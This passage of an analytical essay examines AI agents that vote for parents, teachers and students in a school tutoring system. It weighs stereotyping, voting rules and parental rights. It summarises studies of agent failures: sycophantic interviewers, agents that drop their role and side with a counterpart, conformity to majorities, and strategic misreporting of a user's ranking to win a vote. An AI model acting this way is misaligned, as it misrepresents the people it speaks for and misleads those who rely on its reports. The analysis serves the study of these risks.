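Similarity is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation. People who use the same website may agree with one another, and two opinions can use similar words to recommend opposite things. The comparison also depends on only 33 opinions written after interviews. The users behind these opinions cared enough about a topic to be interviewed on it, so they may have had more distinctive views than other users. A better test would have agents write opinions from memory and then interview the same users on the same topics. If the interviews changed what the agents wrote, the users could say which version was closer to their views.

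### Group averages

An agent that knows little about someone except their age, religion or politics may rely on what it associates with those groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, give two reasons to expect mistakes. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and text that mentions blind people, for example, often comes from sighted people writing about them. A model that speaks as a blind person may therefore say what a sighted person imagines a blind person would say. Training also rewards models for predicting the most likely text, so they tend to give a group's most typical answer and leave out less common ones.

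Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with people from 16 demographic groups, in studies with 3,200 participants. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. When the models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision on questions about these groups' lives and politics, their answers were mostly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions on a question.

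Newer models still have this problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), Bang, Kim and Min gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans and asked them to answer survey questions as those people. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's, and answers within each party were too similar. GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest of the three models, was the most extreme, with less than half as much spread within parties as people had. It answered all of a person's questions at once and at a low reasoning setting, which may have contributed. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that general-purpose post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes this flattening worse.

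Making answers more random increases variety, but it also makes each simulated person inconsistent. With one of the models Bang and colleagues tested, the usual ways of adding variety reduced the consistency of repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level. An agent like that might vote for a project on Monday and against it on Tuesday. The researchers' solution is to give each simulated person stable, invented quirks, such as being more conservative on taxes than most people who share their politics. This makes a simulated public more realistic, but it wouldn't help Marta, because her agent needs to know her actual quirks.

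The evidence is mixed on whether models exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026) instead found that the differences between groups in the typical model's answers were only about a fifth as large as the real ones.

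A model can produce both results if it makes the members of each group too alike. For example, if two equally large groups of parents differ by 1 point in their average support for homework, and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) within each group is also 1, group membership explains 20% of the variation in support. If a model halves the difference between the groups but reduces the standard deviation within them to 0.2, group membership explains 61%. The model then understates the difference between the groups while overstating how much of the variation group membership explains.

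This can't be the whole explanation, because Bang and colleagues also found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times too large. Models may exaggerate political differences while understating many others.

For an individual, the biggest problem is that agents understate how much people within a group differ. Many churchgoing fathers want their children to have thorough sex education. An agent that knows only that a father goes to church may attribute to him the answer it considers typical, and it would make the same mistake for every such father who disagrees with that answer.

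### Interviews that lead or flatter

Interviewing people about the decision itself would fill gaps and reduce the need for stereotypes, but the interviewer can influence the answers. The AI interviewing paper *SparkMe* (2026) defines a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains an assumption or evaluates the person's answer. "How worried are you about Leo's screen time?" assumes that Marta is worried. If she says yes and the interviewer praises her for being thoughtful, she may keep talking about screens and never mention company or fresh air.

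Models are also prone to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. The median rate of sycophancy was 50% under direct questioning and 79% in a debate. If Ruth argued passionately for project work, a sycophantic interviewer would probably agree with her instead of asking why she had set drills in seventeen of her last twenty lessons.

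But flattery doesn't always push people further towards what they already think. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Some then talked to a chatbot before making their final choices. The chatbot made 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the conversations to drive these people further apart.

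Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chatbot's answers outweighed its flattery. People who had talked to it did slightly better on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, it stopped bringing choices closer together but didn't drive them apart.

The chatbot was giving advice, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in an interview meant only to record someone's views. But it suggests that an interviewer that also explains the options may move every parent towards the same position, then record that position in each profile as the parent's own. Some parents would be glad to have learned something, and their new answers might be closer to their considered preferences, but they should still be able to see what they thought before the conversation.

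Human interviewers can also change people's minds. In *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (2025), several parents said their views had shifted during the focus group. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale, so they apparently didn't feel pushed. But people may not notice a leading question. A school could check for this by randomly assigning parents to one of two differently worded interviews. If the two groups' profiles differed noticeably, the wording would be influencing what the agents said.

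### Choosing the highest prediction

Even an agent whose predictions are right on average will tend to overestimate the option it chooses. Imagine that it predicts how much Marta would approve of each of ten lessons. Their true values to her are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's errors are independent draws from the same distribution, so

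prediction = true value + error.

The lesson with the highest prediction is probably good, but its prediction is probably also too high. True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of a high prediction is error. The highest of the ten predictions averages about 2.18, so the lesson the agent chooses is worth about 1.09 on average. The best lesson available averages 1.54, and a random choice would average 0. The agent therefore does much better than chance, but Marta gets, on average, only half the value it told her to expect.

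| Number of lessons | Predicted value of the chosen lesson | Its true value | True value of the best lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The agent's average error is zero across all ten lessons, but 1.09 on the lesson it chooses using its predictions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, also known as the optimizer's curse. For the same reason, companies that invest in the project with the highest forecast return consistently earn less than they expected (*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, 2018).

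The agent could correct its predictions by halving them all, but the same lesson would still come first. A correction can change the choice if the agent is less certain about some lessons than others. Suppose it predicts 1.2 for a familiar reading exercise, with an error variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.25, and 2.0 for an unusual virtual-reality project, with an error variance of 3. Dividing each prediction by one plus its error variance gives the expected true value, which is 0.96 for the reading and 0.5 for the project. An agent that ignored its uncertainty would choose the project because it knew so little about it.

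If the errors are like those in the table, Marta still benefits from having more lessons to choose from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that if independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, selecting more strongly on an imperfect score would always increase the true value. But the true value did not increase steadily in its experiments, so such noise could not have been the only problem.

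Rare but very large errors can make extra options harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme true values, the true value of the highest-scoring options can fall as their scores rise. Suppose that, on top of its usual errors, the agent misreads one lesson in a hundred and adds 10 points to its prediction. The chosen lesson's true value averages about 0.99 when the agent has ten lessons to choose from, but only about 0.77 when it has a hundred, because the larger set is much more likely to include a misread lesson, which the agent will nearly always choose.

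This could affect even a stakeholder agent that votes on only three lessons, since the tutoring system might have picked those three from thousands because it expected the agents to approve them. Publishers could also learn which words win approval and describe ordinary worksheets as "outdoor" or "social".

Marta can undo much of the damage without judging every lesson. If she gave her own view of the three that her agent rated highest of the ten lessons, and the agent chose her favorite, the average true value would rise from 1.09 to about 1.4.

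## What happens to people's values when their agents talk and vote?

Even if an agent knows exactly what Marta wants, the group's decision may not reflect it. The rule that combines the agents' votes can cancel a correct vote or hide a wrong one. If the agents discuss the options first, they can also persuade each other to abandon the views they were meant to represent.

### A geometry lesson

Uchoa and colleagues illustrate their governance layer with the example of a ninth-grader from a low-income household who struggles with abstract maths but does well at hands-on work. The tutoring system offers three geometry lessons: abstract proofs, applications from construction and the trades, and art-based design. The student's agent favours the construction and art lessons. The teacher's agent favours construction, as long as it stays academically rigorous. The parent's agent flags the construction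 lesson because it might steer a poor child away from academic courses, and the regulator's agent rejects it under a policy against sorting students by social background. In this school the regulator outranks everyone, so its rejection is final, and the negotiation agent recommends the art lesson.

Now suppose the parent's agent is wrong. The student's father, Tom, is a carpenter who would love his daughter to learn geometry from roof trusses. His agent guessed from the family's income that he would worry about stereotypes. The mistake doesn't change the outcome, because the regulator's veto rules out the construction lesson whatever Tom's agent says. Tom would still receive an explanation of how the choice respected his concerns about equity, and he may learn only then that his agent had attributed those concerns to him.

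Without the veto, a mistake by Tom's agent can decide the lesson. Suppose each agent can approve any number of lessons, and the lesson with the most approvals wins. The vignette doesn't give every agent's view of every lesson, so this example assumes that nobody approves the proofs, the student's agent approves both other lessons, and Tom would approve only construction but his agent approves only art.

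| Regulator's agent | Teacher's agent | Construction v art, with the agent's vote | Construction v art, with Tom's own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves art | Approves construction | 2–3, art wins | 3–2, construction wins |
| Approves art | Approves both | 2–4, art wins | 3–3, a tie |
| Abstains | Approves construction | 2–2, a tie | 3–1, construction wins |
| Abstains | Approves both | 2–3, art wins | 3–2, construction wins |

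In two of the four cases the mistake changes which lesson the student gets, and in the other two it creates or breaks a tie. So if a school dropped the veto after a year, an agent with an apparently clean record could start choosing the wrong lessons, even though the agent itself had not changed.

### What a vote leaves out

The negotiation agent has no information about how much anyone cares, and the confidence score doesn't measure it. Each approval counts once, even if Tom feels strongly about the construction lesson and the student hardly minds which of her two favourites she gets.

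The negotiation agent has no access to anyone's reasons either, though in this case they would nearly solve the problem. The teacher's agent prioritises rigour, and the parent's agent is trying to avoid a lesson that leads away from academic work. A construction lesson that ended with a proof of why a triangular frame keeps its shape might satisfy both, and perhaps the regulator too. A person who heard both reasons could easily have suggested it. The negotiation agent receives only a conditional approval and a flag, and must choose from three lessons.

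The negotiation agent can't check a vote either. Each stakeholder agent keeps a private log, and the audit agent keeps a shared record with cryptographic links to those logs. The links can show that nobody altered a vote afterwards, but not that Tom agreed with it. Uchoa and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals so that nobody can work out how an individual voted. The noise hardly matters with thousands of voters, but with four or five, enough noise to hide Tom's vote could easily change the winner.

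### Losing a view in conversation

Agents that talked to each other could exchange reasons and might find the lesson with the proof in it, but they would also have to keep their own person's values while they talked. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 agents the profiles of real people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each profile had demographic details and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (a concern with security) to self-expression. The agents held nearly 3,900 conversations in pairs, on topics such as the cost of higher education, and carried a summary of each conversation into the next. Another model then judged which values they had expressed.

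| Model | Agents that expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | Agents whose values later drifted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

So most of the agents misrepresented their people before they had much chance to influence one another. But the drift figures may be too low, because they compare an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, and the agents averaged only about six conversations each. An agent that starts at the model's default position also has little room to drift. The agents represented people with moderate values particularly badly. These people made up 19.8% of the profiles, but only 7% to 13% of the agents ended up moderate on both scales.

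Instructing agents to argue persuasively raised the odds of misrepresentation three- to fivefold, a concern for anyone who wants a forceful advocate. Removing the demographic details raised the share of faithful agents to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. This test used just 82 profiles with a different mix of values, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result is consistent with the evidence that models fall back on group stereotypes, and Tom's agent might have done better if it had never learned his income. Atif and colleagues treat all these percentages as approximate because inferring someone's values from a conversation is subjective.

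Agents can also stop acting for the person they represent. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent buy a hotel room, a car or business supplies from another. In 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model, an agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner. In one case, a customer's agent started proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted one. The researchers looked only at conversations that ended in a deal, so a school that checked only whether its agents had reached agreement would miss all of these failures.

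The buyers' agents did this more often than the sellers'. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training data contains more examples of the business's side of such conversations. If so, a parent's agent might be at a disadvantage against a school's. On average the slip came after seven or eight turns, so agents that only vote would avoid it. Making agents state their role in every message reduced the rate to 9%, but the researchers couldn't try this on the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate. The problem was also rarer between agents playing a doctor and a patient, whose conversation is arguably more like a discussion about lessons than haggling over a car is.

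Frequent mirroring is compatible with the low rate of drift, because an agent can sound equally traditional in all its conversations and still lose track of whose interests it represents partway through one of them.

### Joining the majority

An agent can change its answer because other agents agree on a different one. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven other participants all supported. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% if the others belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% if they belonged to another, even though some of the groups were just "blue" and "green". When the models reasoned before answering, the 13.3% rate fell to 6.7% and most of the difference between groups disappeared. Labels such as "parent" and "teacher" might similarly lead a parent's agent to pay more attention to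 other parents' agents than to a teacher's agent with better information.

The size of the majority can matter too. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tested older models and found that Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when six agents shared an opinion, but only 32.6% when three did. Parents with rare views would usually face the largest majorities.

A school would need to know how stable the votes were before blaming the other agents for any changes. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied exam questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, the copies changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer once the model could see the others' choices. More of these changes corrected a mistake than introduced one.

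That is a reasonable defence of conformity on exam questions, where other people's answers are evidence about the right one, but they are much weaker evidence about what Marta wants. If another agent offers an argument she hasn't considered, her agent should pass it on, but six other parents wanting the worksheet is a poor reason to report that she wants it too.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested opinions instead of facts. Twenty agents discussed a policy that 16 of them had private reasons to oppose. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of those 16 did not oppose it in public. The prompts told them they were probably in the minority and wanted to fit in, but without those statements the figures were still 52% to 92%. For seven of the eight models, opposition rose sharply in at most 26% of discussions when another participant openly objected. The scoring counted neutral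 statements as conformity, so some of these agents may only have been tactful. They were also playing characters in a social situation, and an agent told to report Marta's view might state it more openly. Even so, if a parent's agent keeps quiet out of tact, the school will not learn that the parent objects.

An agent that gives in may still have the information it started with. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined four models that had given up an answer to join a majority, and found that the internal activity of three still represented the fact behind the original answer. If the same is true of preferences, schools could recover a lot of this information by collecting agents' private votes before and after a discussion, then asking parents about any vote that changed.

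Some training could make agents even more accommodating. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model by having two copies with opposing goals negotiate over a dilemma. The copies received no reward if they failed to agree within seven turns. If they agreed, another model scored their solution on how well it promoted a general ideal of human and collective flourishing, not on how much of its goal each side kept. The trained model resolved conflicts much better. But a representative sometimes has to refuse every compromise on offer, and this scheme treats every refusal as a failure. Even without being asked to agree, small Llama agents in *The Social Laboratory* (2025) tended to end debates in agreement.

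### Making the same mistake

Agents can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. Suppose 60 of 100 parents want a project and 40 want a worksheet, and their agents vote wrongly for 20 of them. If those 20 are 12 project supporters and 8 worksheet supporters, in proportion to each side's size, the project still wins by 56 to 44. But if all the agents run on a model biased towards worksheets, all 20 could be project supporters, and the worksheet would win by 60 to 40 even though the agents are still 80% accurate.

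Adding more agents doesn't correct a bias they share. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, one copy of GPT-4o answered 75.1% of the exam questions correctly, and a majority vote among five copies got 76.2%. If the five had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The copies had identical instructions, and agents with different profiles should share fewer mistakes. The size of the difference probably depends on how much the profiles contain, since two agents whose profiles contain nothing relevant will both fall back on the model's default.

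Uchoa and colleagues list this among the open problems with their design, warning that agents on the same model might collude, perhaps inadvertently, by producing similar outputs. They hope the monitoring agents could learn to spot votes that move together. But parents who really agree would produce the same pattern, so a school would have to ask a random sample of parents directly to tell the difference. A shared bias is at least easier to correct than scattered mistakes, because a few dozen honest answers would show its direction and rough size.

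### Misreporting to win

An agent may misstate someone's view by mistake, but doing so can also be good tactics. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards misstating preferences. If a rule picks one winner from three or more options, lets any of them win and leaves nothing to chance, then a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter decides everything.

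Suppose Marta's, Leo's and Ruth's agents rank four lessons. Under the Borda rule, a lesson gets 3 points from each agent that ranks it first, 2 for second place, 1 for third and 0 for last. Marta's true order is project, reading, worksheet, quiz. Leo's order is reading, project, worksheet, quiz, and Ruth's is the same except that she puts the quiz above the worksheet.

| Lesson | All agents report honestly | Only Marta's agent misreports | All agents misreport |
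|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reading | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Worksheet | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Quiz | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, reading wins by a point. Marta's agent can win her the project by moving reading from second place to last. But if the other two agents respond by moving the project to last, reading wins again and all three recorded rankings are false. The worksheet, which nobody truly ranked above third, also comes within a point of winning.

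Marta might be happy with an agent that misreports her ranking to win, or she might be embarrassed by it. Under Google DeepMind's outcome-based definition of representation, her agent should misreport only if she would have done so herself. The choice should be hers, and an agent that misreports should at least keep a record of her true ranking.

Forster and colleagues note that strategic behaviour can depend on whether agents vote at the same time and can see each other's votes, and they propose hiding each agent's policies and preferences from the others. This secrecy makes misreporting harder, because Marta's agent needs to know that reading is the project's main rival. But if it meets the same two agents every week, it could work this out from the results. Secrecy also makes misreporting harder to detect. Uchoa and colleagues want their oversight agent to look for manipulative tactics,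 but without access to the agents' reasons, it couldn't easily tell a tactical ranking from an unusual taste.

### Choosing a rule

Forster and colleagues plan to compare Borda with three rules based on how many agents prefer one option to another. Copeland's rule chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. Ranked Pairs accepts the results of those contests from the most decisive to the least, skipping any that would contradict the results already accepted. Kemeny's rule picks the overall ranking that disagrees least with the agents' rankings.

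In the example, reading beats every other lesson head to head by at least two votes to one, even after Marta's agent misreports. All three of these rules would therefore choose reading, and her agent would gain nothing by misreporting. The theorem still applies to these rules, so misreporting would help an agent in some other cases. It never helps in a simple majority vote between two options. A tutoring system could therefore remove the incentive by offering only two lessons, but this would give more power to whatever picks the two.

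None of these voting rules takes account of how strongly people feel, and none could produce a new option such as the construction lesson with a proof. Forster and colleagues therefore also plan to explore mediation by a language model, which could read the agents' reasons. They warn that when agents reach decisions through conversation, those that speak first or argue most fluently may have too much influence. Voting rules have the advantage that anyone who can see the votes can recalculate the result.

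Sometimes a group can choose several statements instead of a single winner. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, offers guarantees that a set of statements will proportionally represent the opinions people give in their own words. If a school wanted five statements to sum up what 100 parents thought about homework, a group of about 20 who shared a view could expect one of the five to reflect it. This would suit a consultation better than choosing Thursday's lesson, but it would also make errors about minorities serious. If 25 parents wanted no homework at all and their agents gave eight of them a more typical view, only 17 would remain, and the group might lose its statement.

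### Ten ways to write a joint statement

On Habermolt, the deliberation website, agents propose and rank joint statements, and a rule based on head-to-head comparisons picks the winner. Low and colleagues compared this rule with nine other methods on ten of the site's deliberations. The table shows four of them.

Two models judged how well each method's statement represented the agents. For each agent, they read its profile and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a plain one that a model had written in a single step. The score is the share of clear verdicts that favored the method's statement, so the plain statement gets 0.50 by definition. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

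| Method | Representativeness (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Actionability (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes a plain statement | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes, with instructions to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| A model writes 15 candidates and the agents rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

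Low and colleagues had worried that letting agents write the statements they vote on would distort the result, because each agent would be trying to win as well as to represent its user. Habermolt's own method was nevertheless the most representative of the ten methods. But its statements were vague, with an average rating of about 2, which means they gave a direction without specifics. Low and colleagues conclude that being representative conflicts with being specific, since a statement that names a deadline or a responsible person will lose some people's support.

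That is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from one judge. GPT-5.4 mini preferred the specific statement to the plain one in only 26% of its clear verdicts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred it in 87%, almost as often as it preferred Habermolt's own. By Claude's scores, being specific was only a slight disadvantage. Both judges compared the statements with opinions that the agents had written, often from memory, without consulting any users. If those opinions had already slipped towards the model's default, a bland statement would look representative of people who had never seen it.

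Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. At a school, the model might turn "homework should leave room for family life" into a ban on homework after 8 pm. Even if Marta's agent had ranked the original statement first, she might hate the ban, because Leo does his best work at nine. The school would need another vote on the new wording, preferably by the parents themselves.

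## Who should speak for a student when student, parent and teacher disagree?

If the parents vote on a homework ban, Leo will have to live with the result although nobody asked him. The Advisory Governance Layer is fairer in this respect, because it gives each student an agent. But a mother's agent and her son's can then end up on opposite sides.

Suppose Leo is now fourteen. During a unit on human evolution, he asks the tutoring system for a written debate between two biologists, one Christian and one atheist, about whether evolution leaves any room for God. Marta has brought him up in her church and has added a rule to her profile that he should see no material arguing against religious belief until he is sixteen. Ruth, his science teacher, thinks the debate is the system's best material on the limits of scientific evidence.

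### What a parent's vote can mean

Marta's agent votes to reject the debate. That vote could express Marta's own values, her judgement of Leo's interests, or Leo's wishes as she understands them.

| What the agent expresses | What Marta might say | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Her own values | "I want him to grow up in our faith" | Marta |
| Her judgement of Leo's interests | "Church has been a comfort since his grandfather died, and this would upset him" | Anyone with good evidence about Leo |
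| Leo's wishes, as she reports them | "He isn't interested in that sort of argument" | Leo |

Leo's request shows that he is interested, whatever Marta believes. Her worry about his grandfather is harder to settle, but it is still a claim about Leo, and Ruth may know that he has been cheerfully arguing about God with his lab partner since September. Marta also wants Leo to share her faith, and nothing Ruth knows about him could show that she doesn't. People can only dispute whether her wish should decide what he reads.

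The stored rule doesn't record which of these Marta meant, so her agent can't report it. In a sample analysis of an elementary school, *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* lists parents as representatives of their children's interests. That role covers Marta's worry about his grandfather but not her hopes for his faith.

A school that mixes up these meanings may also count Marta twice. If she filled in Leo's profile when he was twelve, his agent relies on her account of his wishes. With equal votes, the debate then loses two to one. If Leo fills in the profile himself, the debate wins two to one, although Marta and Ruth have not changed their minds.

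The layer also protects Marta's privacy more than Leo's. It hides her reasons from the school, but her agent has to see the debate to reject it, and she gets an explanation afterwards. Leo may not have wanted his mother to know he was asking. If he finds out that she knows, he may ask a search engine next time, where neither Marta nor Ruth can help him with the answer.

### A teacher's opinions and a teacher's job

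Ruth's vote can be ambiguous too. She may think the debate teaches something the course requires, or she may be an atheist who would enjoy seeing Leo read it. Her job gives her duties she might not have chosen, such as treating the beliefs of her students' families fairly. An agent that votes as "the teacher" should express her professional judgement, not her religious views.

If Ruth would also recommend an equally rigorous debate in which the Christian biologist came off better, her vote is probably about teaching. An agent that learned her preferences from her messages would struggle to tell this, because people don't say which of their opinions are professional.

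Teachers also disagree about what their job is. *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* reports focus groups with 27 university teachers. One expected employers to want graduates who could work with AI systems, while another wanted to teach critical thinking and not how to use such systems. Both were giving professional opinions, so a school that wants its teachers' agents to speak for the profession has to specify which duties it means. Otherwise the agents will choose, probably by following the model's default.

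### How well do adults know what a child feels?

Marta lives with Leo, but she may not be the best judge of whether the debate would upset him. A meta-analysis by De Los Reyes and colleagues (2015) combined 341 studies from 1989 to 2014 that compared what parents, teachers and young people reported about the same child's mental health. The average correlation between two people's reports was 0.28, according to the summary in *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*. At that level, one person's report accounts for about 8% of the variation in another's.

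People agreed slightly more about problems they could see, such as aggression (0.30), than about inner ones, such as anxiety (0.25). They also agreed more if they saw the child in the same setting, as a mother and father do. The gap between visible and inner matters is larger in research on children's quality of life. A 2001 review of 14 studies by the psychologists Christine Eiser and Rachel Morse found correlations above 0.5 between parents' and children's reports of physical matters, such as symptoms and activity, but below 0.3 for emotional and social ones. So Marta can probably report how Leo sleeps more accurately than how he feels about God.

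Adults may also miss problems. In *Cross-informant ratings on emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali adolescents*, parents and teachers reported fewer problems than the adolescents did. Family conflict was among the factors associated with disagreement between the reports. If that holds elsewhere, an agent should be especially careful about relying on a parent's account when the family is in conflict.

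These low correlations may arise because children behave differently in different places, so adults' reports can differ without anyone being wrong. According to *Associations Between Reward and Future-Related Orientations and General and Specific Mental Health Issues in Adolescence*, reviews by De Los Reyes and colleagues support this explanation over the view that behaviour is the same everywhere and any difference between reports is measurement error. Leo might be miserable on Sunday evenings, when the family used to visit his grandfather, and happy in Ruth's laboratory on Tuesdays.

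*Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* tests a statistical model that separates what all the reports share from differences due to where the informant sees the young person and whether the informant is that young person. Averaging the reports would lose this information. If Marta's agent predicted that the debate would upset Leo badly and Ruth's predicted that it wouldn't upset him at all, the average would be that it would upset him a bit, which might not be true anywhere. It would be more useful to keep both predictions, which together suggest that he should read the debate at school.

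These studies measured symptoms and wellbeing, and parents may know their children's tastes in lessons better or worse than the children's moods. But the studies are a good reason not to base Leo's agent on Marta's answers, because the agent could reproduce her account of him perfectly and still have little accurate information about him.

### Preferences that school is meant to change

Leo's agent would be hard to specify even if he filled in his own profile carefully. The designer can at least try to capture the views Marta already holds, but Leo is still forming his. One purpose of school is to give him interests he would not have chosen. At twelve, he would have voted to watch videos every afternoon. An agent that got him this would have represented him accurately, but he might never have found out that he liked measuring rainfall.

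Its votes would also affect its later accuracy. If the agent kept choosing what Leo enjoyed last month, he would encounter fewer new things and have fewer chances to change his mind. After a year, its predictions might be excellent because it had helped keep his preferences from changing. Shen (2025) warns in *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* that overly prescriptive systems can hold students to fixed learning paths, but does not test how often this happens.

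Asking what Leo would want on reflection doesn't solve the problem, because his education will affect how he reflects. There are two possible Leos at thirty, for example. One read the debate at fourteen, kept asking questions, left the church at nineteen and is glad he did. The other never read anything like it, helps to run the youth group and is equally glad he stayed. Each approves of his own upbringing, so we can't use their approval to decide which upbringing to choose.

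The philosopher Joel Feinberg noticed this circle in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Parents may want to respect the adult their child will become, but who that adult is depends partly on what the parents do. Feinberg answered that children help to shape themselves from early on. A small child already has a temperament and some leanings that parents can follow, and the child does more of the shaping every year.

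Leo asked the question about God himself, and he is old enough for that to count much more than it would have at four. His agent should report the question as he asked it and record the date, so that nobody mistakes it for a permanent trait. It should not try to predict what he will believe at thirty. If somebody needs to argue on behalf of the adult Leo, a separate agent should do so under its own name. Otherwise Leo could ask for one thing and hear his own agent vote for another.

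### Keeping his future open

Feinberg used the circle to explain a kind of right that children hold in trust. A baby who cannot walk already has a right to walk down the street one day, and someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate it now. In the same way, adults can violate a child's future right to choose a religion or a career by making sure the choice never really arises. Feinberg therefore wanted education to send children into adulthood with as many open opportunities as possible.

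He would presumably let Leo read the debate, since Leo can keep his faith after reading it but can't weigh arguments he has never seen. Marta could reply that she is only asking Leo to wait two years. That is a good reply for this rule, because a boy who reads the debate at sixteen still has his whole adult life to choose. The reply would be much weaker if her rules also covered the rest of the library.

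The philosopher Claudia Mills raises the deeper objection that no upbringing keeps every option open. Spending every Sunday in church teaches a child what it is like to belong to one, which sampling five religions for a month each does not. Counting Leo's options therefore won't show which childhood is more open. Feinberg's principle works best as a ban on closing off large parts of life, and one debate is a small matter to decide with it.

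### What a close family needs

In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that children need a loving adult with real authority over them, and that adults gain something from being that person that they can't get from any other relationship. They conclude that parents have the rights this relationship requires. Parents may take their children to church and talk about what they love, because a parent who hid all this would be a stranger to them. But Brighouse and Swift don't think parents have a further right to shape their children's values, and they think children have a strong interest in learning to judge those values for themselves.

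On this view, Marta is free to tell Leo over dinner why she thinks the atheist is wrong. She doesn't need to control what he reads at school to be close to him, and a ban might give them less to talk about.

Marta could fairly object that this misdescribes what she is doing. She takes Leo to church because she believes God requires it, and the closeness is a welcome side effect. She might add that if he loses his faith, they will lose the most important thing they share. Brighouse and Swift can answer that her belief about her duty doesn't by itself give her authority over another person, even her son. The strength of that answer depends on whether parents' authority has to be justified to the child, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

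### Sharing authority

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the political theorist Amy Gutmann argues for dividing authority over education among parents, citizens and professional educators, rather than giving it all to the state, to parents, or to experts who claim to be neutral. She says that none of the three groups may use education to stifle rational deliberation about competing ways of life, or exclude any educable child from an adequate education.

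Gutmann's division of authority fits a stakeholder system better than the other theories do, because the system already has agents for families, teachers and public bodies. But the layer can easily replace shared authority with a fixed ranking. If the school ranks parents above teachers, Marta's agent wins every time the two conflict. Gutmann would leave Marta free to teach Leo at home and to argue with other parents about school policy, but would also leave Ruth some independence in the classroom. A rule against hearing one side of an argument about religion seems to be the kind of restriction Gutmann's first limit forbids.

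Critics reply that the limit is biased from the start, because it favours parents who value deliberation over those who think faith should come before criticism. Gutmann can reply that citizens who have never learned to weigh arguments can't share in governing. That is a serious point about a whole education, but it is somewhat out of proportion as an objection to a two-year delay.

### Stronger rights for parents

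The legal scholar Stephen Gilles defended a much wider parental authority in "On Educating Children: A Parentalist Manifesto" (1996). He argued that the state should defer to any reasonable choice parents make, because parents usually love their children and know them better than officials do, and because reasonable people disagree about what a good life is. The political theorist William Galston adds that people need room to live by their deepest beliefs, and that for many of them raising children is a large part of doing so.

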